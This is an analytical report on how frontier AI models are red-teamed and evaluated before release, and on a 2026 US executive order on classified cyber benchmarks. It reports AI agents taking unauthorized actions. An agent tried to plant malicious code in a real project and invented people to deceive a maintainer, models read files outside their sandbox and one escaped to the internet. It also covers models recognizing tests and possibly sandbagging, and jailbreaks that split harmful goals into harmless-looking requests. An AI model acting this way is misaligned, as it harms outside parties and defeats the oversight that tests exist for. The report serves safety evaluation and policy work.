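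The reply is right about rare problems and unforeseen products, but a developer should still test what already exists. Before release, a developer has a chat interface, filters, account rules and a team that handles reports of misuse, and a red team can test all of these together. The supermarket has to test its own app, but Kennedy and colleagues warn that such companies may be unable or unwilling to do so and may simply trust that the model is safe. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring model developers to tell customers which combinations they tested.

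Macro-level testing is also harder to standardize. Two teams can compare how often they got past a filter more easily than they can compare their opinions on whether a product should exist. A standard could require the wider review and a written response to it, but use success rates only for attacks on a defined system.

### Rules for recruiting, briefing and judging

A standard should require organizers to record the exact instructions they gave testers, including anything they said in person, and to leave some of the testers' time free of assigned categories. ARIA's questionnaire asked red-teamers whether they had caused harm outside the scenario, which is a simple way to identify harms that the instructions didn't cover.

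Worked examples in training may help testers succeed, but they may also lead everyone to try the same tricks. Organizers could give examples to half the team and compare the number and variety of flaws that each half finds. Training should also prepare testers for disturbing material. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* notes that exposure to it can harm testers and reduce their productivity, so in a long exercise with little support, they may find fewer flaws than expected for the hours they work.

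Organizers should recruit testers to match the threat profile, using skilled attackers to estimate what a determined criminal could do and ordinary users to learn what happens to customers. They should report how many people applied, how they selected testers and how many testers contributed results, because a few experts may produce most of the results, as happened in the public competition to hijack AI agents.

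Rewards should depend on how serious and new a flaw is, under rules that testers see in advance. Paying per violation encourages testers to collect easy ones. Testers should also receive some hourly pay, because someone who earns nothing from a failed attack has little reason to keep trying against a strong safeguard or to record the failures.

At least two annotators should judge each dialogue independently before discussing it, and the report should give their agreement both before and after calibration. Calibration makes verdicts more consistent, but the early disagreements show where the definition of a violation is unclear. The report should give kappa as well as the percentage of matching verdicts, because the percentage alone can overstate how reliable human annotators are, as it can for automated graders. If two annotators each find violations in 18 percent of dialogues and agree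 on 80 percent of dialogues, chance alone would produce about 70 percent agreement, so their kappa is only 0.32.

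## How the leading laboratories test before release

The company releasing a model usually decides who attacks it, what instructions they follow, and what counts as a successful attack. It then publishes the results with the model in a "system card". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long and covers attacks on the safeguards by Anthropic and three outside firms.

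Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos helps with more tasks in biology and computer security and is for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions that followed in November.

When someone sends Fable a request, a program called a probe checks the model's internal calculations for signs that the subject is hacking. If it finds any, a second language model reads the conversation and helps decide whether to block the request. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, usually answers blocked requests instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

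### Four tests of Fable's cyber safeguards

Anthropic reports four tests of whether people can get past these safeguards to carry out cyberattacks. The table compares the tests with the main fields of the record NIST suggests.

| Field | Trajectory Labs | 10a Labs | Gray Swan | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws | Get output usable in an attack | Exploit known flaws in 24 scenarios; get useful answers to 200 questions | Complete tasks such as ransomware and data theft in a closed test environment |
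| Team | People; number and expertise not stated | People and programs; number and expertise not stated | A program trained on many red-teaming methods | A language model without safeguards |
| Time | About 74 hours | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attempts | Over 6,500 requests | Over 6,700 prompts | Not stated | Up to 400 calls to Fable; eight runs per model |
| Access | Fable with its safeguards | Fable with its safeguards | Fable with its safeguards | Fable with its safeguards; the attacker learns what they block and can go back and try again |
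| Result | No working attack with Fable alone; four with a second model's help | No usable output | No working attacks; useful answers to two questions | About as resistant as Fable 5 |

Seventy-four hours is about a twentieth of the time the three criminals have in the invented exercise. Whether 74 hours is enough depends on the attacker the test is meant to represent. In its account of these tests, Anthropic doesn't specify that attacker's skill, money or time, or how much the outside testers knew about the filters.

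The failed attempts set only modest upper limits on the success rate. If Gray Swan's 24 scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, 24 failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 12 percent. Its program got no useful answers to 100 clearly harmful questions, which gives an upper limit of about 3 percent. Both successes were among 100 "dual-use" questions, whose answers can help defenders as well as attackers.

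Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks, but Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed what Fable had done in all 11. In one, Fable had found and repaired a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable the overall goal. Four of these ten sessions produced a working attack, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

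Anthropic counts no breaks of Fable's safeguards, but the testers succeeded four times by NIST's standard, under which the team tries to achieve the harmful goal itself. A working attack is equally useful to a criminal whichever model wrote each part, so the main question is whether the weaker model could have done it alone. Anthropic says it expects so. This would be easy to check by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable's help. If it failed all four, Fable would have contributed something important that the policy permits.

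Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak. It rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find them. These ratings are more informative than a success rate. But Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is severe in all four respects. A jailbreak that works on every task but that only experts could find might not qualify, so Anthropic's finding may not rule out a jailbreak of that kind.

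### A stronger attacker changes the ranking

Gray Swan, which ran the public hijacking competition, has since made a fixed benchmark from 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. With 15 attempts, these attacks hijacked Fable 5.1 only 1.0 percent of the time, and 0.3 percent in coding scenarios. Most models from other companies were hijacked between 24 and 53 percent of the time.

Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. Shade hijacked Fable 5.1 in 9.3 percent of attempts. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the rate rose to 56.9 percent. The table gives the share of successful attempts against four Claude models, all using extended reasoning. The last column shows the results with an added filter that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

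| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker but much worse against Shade, the stronger one, so a company relying on the earlier results would have picked the more vulnerable model. Fable 5.1 did best with the filter on, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life, because a real attacker can't practice on the target's exact task or make 200 attempts unnoticed. But Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models, so an attacker who practiced on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

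Every successful attack by the stronger version reached Fable's users through the fallback. The cyber filter sent about 64 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8, and Shade hijacked that model in nearly nine in ten of those cases. It never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself, though these may have been easier to resist because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking. Still, a filter meant to prevent cyber misuse exposed users to hijacking, and a red team that tested only Fable's own answers would have missed this.

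A report must therefore state exactly which parts of the system the testers attacked. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on this point three days after publication. The original text could give the impression that the red team had attacked the whole monitoring system, when it had attacked one key component.

OpenAI describes its tests of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, as internal and external jailbreak testing followed by repairs. It repeats attacks found in earlier rounds to check that they still fail, then runs its latest automated attackers to look for new weaknesses.

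Automated red-teaming of the previous model, GPT-5.6, had found "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many tasks, and OpenAI improved its filters to cover them. OpenAI also reports that Astra is "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In another summary, OpenAI bases part of the safety comparison on difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, and calls the result an improvement both in handling unsafe requests and in avoiding needless refusals. Such a comparison helps customers decide whether to upgrade. To decide whether the new model is safe enough, they would also need to know how often the attacks still succeed.

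### From evidence to a judgment

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. Under these principles, the developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve, including which harms they must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Next it writes a plan that lists the safeguards and explains how they will meet those requirements together. It then gathers evidence, for example from red-teaming, and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. Finally, it arranges to reassess the safeguards after release, at regular intervals and when something important changes.

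The order matters because a developer that writes its requirements after seeing the results can choose ones the model already meets. The principles are voluntary and let the developer decide what level of safety is required, much as NIST's draft does.

Anthropic works from its own policies, including a "Frontier Compliance Framework" that it uses for both California's law and the European Code. Its card is strong on two of the British steps, the plan and the evidence. It explains how the filters work, which version each test used and where some tests fell short. It is weaker on requirements and on judging sufficiency.

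In one test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had a version with reduced safety training run simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to inflame social divisions. The model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive. The scores were too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between levels of ability, and Claude simulated the targets, so nobody knew whether real people would have believed the messages.

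Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could have raised them before the test. If a high score is inconclusive, only a low score could have given a clear answer. A standard should require developers to write down in advance what they will do after each possible result, including an inconclusive one. In this case, the normally trained model refused the tasks, which was a separate reason to consider release safe.

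The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about biology in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), his review of the card for the November versions. The card describes a capability evaluation in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. The result determines how strong the safeguards need to be. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet 27 of the 32 participants in two exercises said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

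Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 remained below its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the company's decisions are mostly good, but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Without a specified score, each new model can be a little more capable than the last and still be judged below the threshold. The participants' opinions are also weaker evidence than results from a comparison group working without the model.

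### What outsiders found after release

The June 2026 release of Claude Fable 5 is a useful case for checking whether tests predict what people find later, because the dates are close together.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the two models on June 9. To release them "both safely and quickly", Anthropic had set their filters to block too much rather than too little, and the filters intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Anthropic's system card reported that both employees and outsiders had red-teamed the cyber safeguards. On June 12, Anthropic suspended access after a US government order based on export controls, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. A jailbreak had prompted the order. Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that both models were back by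 July 1, with a new filter that blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases".

If the testers had found this jailbreak before release, Anthropic would presumably have blocked it, so the tests seem to have missed a flaw that the government considered serious enough to restrict the model. One case can't show how often such tests fail, and the people who found this flaw within three days may have been exceptionally skilled. But the case does show that a clean report from several teams can become outdated within a week.

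The 99 percent figure is also incomplete without a number of attempts. If one attempt in 100 gets through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 25 times has a 22 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The remaining risk depends on whether Anthropic notices the failed attempts and closes the account, so a retest should cover the monitoring as well as the filter.

Developers also loosen safeguards after release. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Most users will welcome the change because the old filter interrupted questions about laboratory results and symptoms, but a filter that blocks far fewer requests may also let through some dangerous ones. Red-team results for the June filter are poor evidence of how well the August one works, so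 a standard should require a new test after a change this large.

An outside tester of Fable 5.1 noticed the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during a test. The tester investigated and found that an earlier release, Fable 5, had used the same weakness without anyone noticing at the time. Anthropic rates the incident as minor, but acknowledges that its own evaluations of the model's behavior missed both this and the more serious incidents of the summer, all of which outside evaluators caught.

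That is good evidence for using external evaluators and keeping full logs. With full logs, a developer that learns of a new flaw can search the records of older models, which may still be on the market. The number of cases it finds would also directly measure what the earlier tests missed.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model detects 60 percent of tests, and gives harmful help in 1 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Testers will measure a rate of 2.6 percent, but the rate in ordinary use will be 5 percent if the model never mistakes ordinary use for a test. Running thousands more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the measurement but would not close this gap.

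A model may also be more likely to carry out a dangerous task when it recognizes the task as an exercise, so a test can overstate the rate of dangerous behavior as well as understate it. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by raising the measured rate.

Anthropic checked in two ways whether Mythos 5.1 recognized when it was being evaluated. It searched the reasoning the model wrote during training for remarks about being graded, which were more common in coding tasks than in tasks designed to train good behavior. It also examined the model's internal calculations and found signs that the model sometimes recognized an evaluation without mentioning it in its reasoning. A count of written remarks therefore gives only a minimum for how often the model recognized evaluations. Anthropic found little sign that the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

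Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. When told to control what it wrote in its reasoning, Mythos 5.1 did so better than nearly all its predecessors. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

A model's ability to detect that it is being tested probably affects some safeguards more than others. A trained refusal depends directly on how the model interprets the situation. A separate filter that reads the conversation works independently, and will often block a dangerous request whether or not the model interprets it as real. Testers should therefore report results for refusals and filters separately, and be more skeptical of good refusal results. They could also mix test tasks with disguised copies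 of real requests and check whether the model behaves the same way on both.

### When tests reached the outside world

Testers can make a test more realistic by connecting it to the real internet, but in 2026 several such tests went wrong. AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of the 122 runs in one series by the UK AI Security Institute. Seventeen of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it.

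A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so customers would not have encountered the model in this form. But testers learn the most about a model's abilities under these conditions. Anthropic blamed failures in both the security controls and the model's behavior.

The hacks that led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic also happened during tests. In OpenAI's case, the victims included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a further account of cases in which Claude had acted on real websites.

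In response to these events, Anthropic in August raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehavior from "very low" to "low". It also paused some external cyber evaluations, tightened containment and monitoring, and kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. eWeek reports that a newer assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

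GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and exploit them without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and closer monitoring of its use of software tools among the new restrictions.

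### What a standard should require for containment

Red-teaming an agent that can break into computers requires rules to protect outsiders as well as rules to make the result valid. None of the guidance discussed so far treats the test itself as a major source of danger.

By default, the test should run against copies of real services, with no internet access. A team that needs live access should give a written reason, list the addresses the agent may reach, and have a person approve any action that affects someone outside the test. The maintainer the agent tried to deceive had presumably never agreed to take part in a safety evaluation.

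Testers should also assume that the agent will sometimes try to leave the test environment. In the UK institute's series, about 8 percent of runs included an unauthorized action. At that rate, a team doing only 20 runs has an 82 percent chance of seeing at least one. Someone should therefore attack the environment before the model goes into it, and a monitoring system that the agent can't alter should be able to stop the run. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both used the same weakness, so it seems worth repeating this check for each new model, since a more capable one may find a way out that its predecessor missed.

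If something escapes the test environment, the organization running the test should tell those affected within a fixed time, preserve the logs and check whether earlier models did the same. Its report should include harmless incidents and the number of runs, so that readers can calculate an incident rate. The contract between a developer and an external evaluator should specify who is responsible for containment, because each may otherwise assume the other is.

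Better containment has drawbacks. An agent in a closed network full of invented companies may recognize the test more easily, and outside testers may see less of the model. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking filters on, as part of stricter security for testing. The requirement is understandable after the summer's events, but NIST advises developers to test without safeguards too, and the European Code calls for access to versions with few safeguards. If only the developer's employees can test the unprotected model, outsiders can't check how much the safeguards block.

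One solution is to have external evaluators test the unprotected version inside a secure facility, under the same monitoring as the developer's staff. They could leave with their results but not the model. This would be slower and more expensive than giving them remote access, so it makes sense mainly for testing the most dangerous abilities.

### Flexibility, secrecy and self-chosen tests

Developers have a good argument against a standard that prescribes exact tests, because their tests quickly become outdated. Anthropic dropped the cyber benchmark CyberGym after its models came close to the maximum score. It also removed two tasks from its internal attack test and added seven. If a standard written in early 2026 had prescribed the earlier version of Shade, companies could still be reporting single-digit hijacking rates for models that the stronger version hijacks most of the time.

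A company that can change its tests whenever it likes can make its models appear to improve. Anthropic handled this well by running the new version of its internal attack test on three older models as well as Fable 5.1. A standard could require this without requiring the test to stay the same. It could also require companies to correct old results. Gray Swan discovered that some hijacking runs in earlier system cards had used extended reasoning but were labelled as not using it, and Anthropic published the corrected figures.

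Outsiders have a harder time judging whether a laboratory is right to withhold information. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's chapter on the model's behavior with the company's internal discussions. It told the model that it didn't want to publish competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims without enough support. The risk of misuse is a strong reason for withholding details, since a red-team report with working jailbreaks would help attackers before the developer could fix the flaws. Competitive sensitivity is a weaker reason because it could cover almost anything embarrassing.

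Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but flagged omissions, including two further incidents similar to the sandbox case. Anthropic replied that it needed permission from third parties to describe them and considered them less worrying. That may be true, but readers have only the company's word for it. METR, which tested the model's research abilities, also relied partly on a source it could not disclose. The review by the company's own model did reveal gaps, but one by an outside reviewer with access to the same records would be much more convincing.

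The critics mainly object that companies choose the thresholds as well as the tests. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers, although the model wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defenses removed. Anthropic's higher tier requires fully autonomous operations with new methods of attack, and the company had not yet seen the model develop any such methods. Both decisions may be correct under the companies' own definitions, but because those definitions differ, the labels alone can't show that Astra is the more dangerous model.

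Outsiders can't write a good test for every new model in advance, as the developers say, but the critics are also right that a company shouldn't decide alone what its results mean. A workable standard could let each developer choose its methods but require it to submit the threat profile, the measure and the release threshold to an independent body before testing begins. After testing, that body would see the full record, including incidents the developer doesn't want to publish, and state publicly whether the result met the threshold.

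## The US executive order of June 2026: a classified benchmark and a voluntary review

The US government now sets its own threshold for the most capable AI models, but outsiders can't see it. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs federal agencies to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to offer developers a voluntary review before release. The measuring process is classified, and the White House has also kept the rules of the review private.

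### What Section 3 requires

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the agencies 60 days to develop the benchmark and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes this decision after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

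The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure. The government gets access for up to 30 days before these partners do. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

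Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could give the government two days and still comply with the text of the order. The framework may also set a minimum, but the order does not require one. The European Code, by contrast, gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of a suitable minimum for one evaluation.

Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. It doesn't specify what happens if the government finds a covered model too dangerous to release. But the government has other powers, including export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. After that, a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

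### A measure of capability

The benchmark measures what a model can do, and Section 3 doesn't call for testing whether the model's safeguards hold. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so a test with the safeguards off would give both the same score and would not show whether a criminal could get help from the public version. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make it a covered model.

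A capability threshold is still useful to red teams because it can identify the models that most need strong safeguards, but it has to be accurate. Suppose a benchmark has 41 tasks and a model is covered if it solves at least 21. A model that would solve 45 percent of all such tasks should fall below the threshold, but it has about a one in four chance of reaching it by luck. The government could reduce this error with more tasks or repeated runs, but outsiders don't know whether it has done either.

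The Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the agency that helps protect civilian networks) are responsible for the work. They consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, which is NIST's only role. The order does not name the US AI center. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believe the order assigns work the center was already doing to a new group.

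The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several possible gaps in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money and leaves the roles of some organizations unclear. If the government collects sensitive details about many companies' models in one place, its systems become a more attractive target for hackers.

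### A finished framework that the public can't read

On August 3, a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official would not describe the contents or say when companies would start using it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so observers had expected to see the details. The official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

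Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, adds that the official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report results. The White House discussed the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies. Forlini calls the text they reviewed a draft and could not establish whether it was final, so "complete" may have meant only that a draft was ready to discuss.

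The White House still had not released the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On October 13, Conner still listed basic open questions, such as which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of early December, there is no sign that the White House has published it, so outsiders still don't know what the agencies wrote in response to the order.

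Government reviews began before the framework was ready. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a cyber model later that month. These cases show that companies will cooperate, but not how thorough the reviews were.

### The US AI center's agreements and independence

By May 2026, the US AI center had testing agreements with five developers. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but according to the Congressional Research Service they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the announcement soon disappeared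 from the department's website. The department gave no immediate explanation. The deletion makes it harder for outsiders to learn what the companies promised, though it doesn't end the agreements.

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its reports, although it would continue to test models internally. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and cited the center's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

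The center also kept losing directors. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, pointed out in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary that one had lasted four days and the next about three months. Khanna also asked why the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI plan.

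In November, the Associated Press reported that officials had asked the center's staff to answer informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which carries the story, attributes this to two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The story gives no example of an altered finding, but a tester that answers to politicians who also want to promote the industry has a conflict of interest.

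The center still publishes some research, although the same story says that it has "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list of the center's publications includes evaluations of three Chinese models released since June (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3), the October guidance on incidents and the November draft on uplift studies. The list includes no new report devoted to an American model, even though the center has agreements with five American developers. Such reports were already rare, and the last one on the list seems to date from late 2024. The public therefore still depends mainly on the companies' own system cards for information about American models.

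### A published test: Kimi K3

One of those three evaluations, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shows how much a government can publish about a test of hacking ability. The US AI center and the UK AI Security Institute published it a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026.

The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into a working attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the benchmark grades progress across 16 capabilities, so a model can earn a fair score without completing an attack.

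The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
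| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, did worse than Kimi K3 on both tests, scoring 24.4 percent on ExploitBench and averaging 11 steps on the other.

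The assessment gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the ExploitBench scores and for each model's overall cyber ability. Kimi K3's overall interval is wider than the others because the institutes estimated its ability from ExploitBench alone. The scale works much like the mixed model in NIST's statistical guidance. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model with that lead has a 91 percent chance.

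Readers can also calculate the uncertainty in the other results. One success in ten network attacks is compatible with a true success rate of 0.3 to 45 percent. If the true rate is 10 percent, another ten attempts would have a 35 percent chance of producing no successes, and the main reported finding would then have been that Kimi K3 can't complete the attack. Kimi K3 had no successes on the 41 browser flaws, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7 percent if those flaws are a random sample of similar ones. The large gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models is much more certain than either of these figures.

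The institutes also describe the limits of the network test. Nobody defends the network, setting off alarms does not count against the model, and the designers built in a path for the attack. The institutes conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access, though such systems could include those of many small businesses, such as dental practices.

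Like the classified benchmark, this evaluation mainly measured capability. The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. They left Kimi K3's own safeguards in place and found that these didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore doesn't show which model would be more useful to a criminal. The American models are more capable, but their public versions have filters, while anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without them.

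### What an outsider can check

An outsider can apply most of the five checks on a standard to the Kimi K3 assessment, but hardly any to the classified benchmark.

| Check | Classified benchmark | Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and public review | Only of the order itself | Yes, for the description, the results and the public benchmark |
| Repetition by another team | No | Yes for ExploitBench; the network test also requires the simulated network |
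| Recovery of a planted flaw | No | Possible with a deliberately altered copy of the model |
| Agreement with other measures | No, unless the government names the covered models | Yes |
| Prediction of later findings | No | Yes, but slowly |

Tests are easiest to repeat on a model with public weights, since the developer can't change or withdraw the version that the institutes tested. A university with enough computing power could rerun ExploitBench on it and compare the result with the 32 percent score, but it couldn't do this for the American models because it couldn't switch off their safeguards.

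Planted flaws can also test a capability evaluation, but there the error to look for is a missed ability. A researcher could train a copy of Kimi K3 to do badly whenever it recognized a test, then give it to another team without telling them. If that team reported that the model was weak and didn't notice it was underperforming on purpose, its procedure would be vulnerable to sandbagging. A developer could test the classified benchmark the same way by submitting an altered model, but only with the government's agreement.

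Both Kimi K3 tests rank the leading American models first, Kimi K3 second and GLM-5.2 third. UK AISI planned a further comparison on 70 narrower tasks, with five attempts at each, once the weights were public. Even if the only published result of the classified benchmark were a list of covered models, outsiders could check whether those models also did best on public tests. The order doesn't require the government to publish such a list.

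Later events can test a published assessment only on what it measured. In August, according to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The joint assessment had measured whether the model could attack systems when told to, so the escape neither confirms nor contradicts its scores. The escape suggests that the next assessment should also measure whether a model stays inside its test environment.

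### What secrecy protects

The White House has not explained in detail why it keeps the framework private, but there is a good case for keeping at least the benchmark secret, because developers can train their models on published tests. ExploitBench, for example, uses known flaws, so a model's training data may include descriptions of some of them, and its score may overstate its ability to attack unfamiliar software. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST accepts this argument for its own testing program, which scores models on data that developers can't see.

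Publishing a benchmark for advanced hacking might also help attackers directly. The NSA may want to include tasks that use unpatched flaws or methods resembling its own operations, and publishing those would be reckless. There is also some reason to hide the threshold, since a developer that knew it exactly could train its model to score just below it and avoid the review.

These arguments are strongest for the test tasks and much weaker for everything else. NIST still plans to publish each model's scores with their uncertainty. The government could also publish the number of tasks and runs, the size of the error and how often two teams reach the same decision, without revealing the tasks. It could probably name the covered models too. Naming them might tell thieves which models are worth stealing, but OpenAI has already announced that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's highest level of cyber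 risk.

A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects to the secrecy because most staff at the AI laboratories have no security clearance. Engineers who can't learn what the government measures can't prepare for it or notice faulty tasks. Princeton's researchers found wrong answer keys in a public customer-service benchmark only because they could see the tasks.

The Federation of American Scientists offers a way to check the benchmark without publishing it. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the expertise and authority to catch mistakes. The order clearly gives the director the power to set the standard. It is less explicit about who decides which models meet it, but it names no other official to do so.

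The proposal would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers already do technical work for the government under long-term agreements. They have secure facilities and suitable staff, so they could presumably work with the classified tasks. Their agreements restrict outside work, which means they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies with clearance would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since an electricity company currently can't know whether it could qualify.

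The federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, and time is short if a review lasts at most 30 days. But the second assessor could do much of the work outside that period. It could, for example, run the benchmark on ten older models and compare its decisions with the NSA's. Publishing only the number of models on which the two agreed, such as nine of the ten, would give outsiders their first evidence of the benchmark's reliability.

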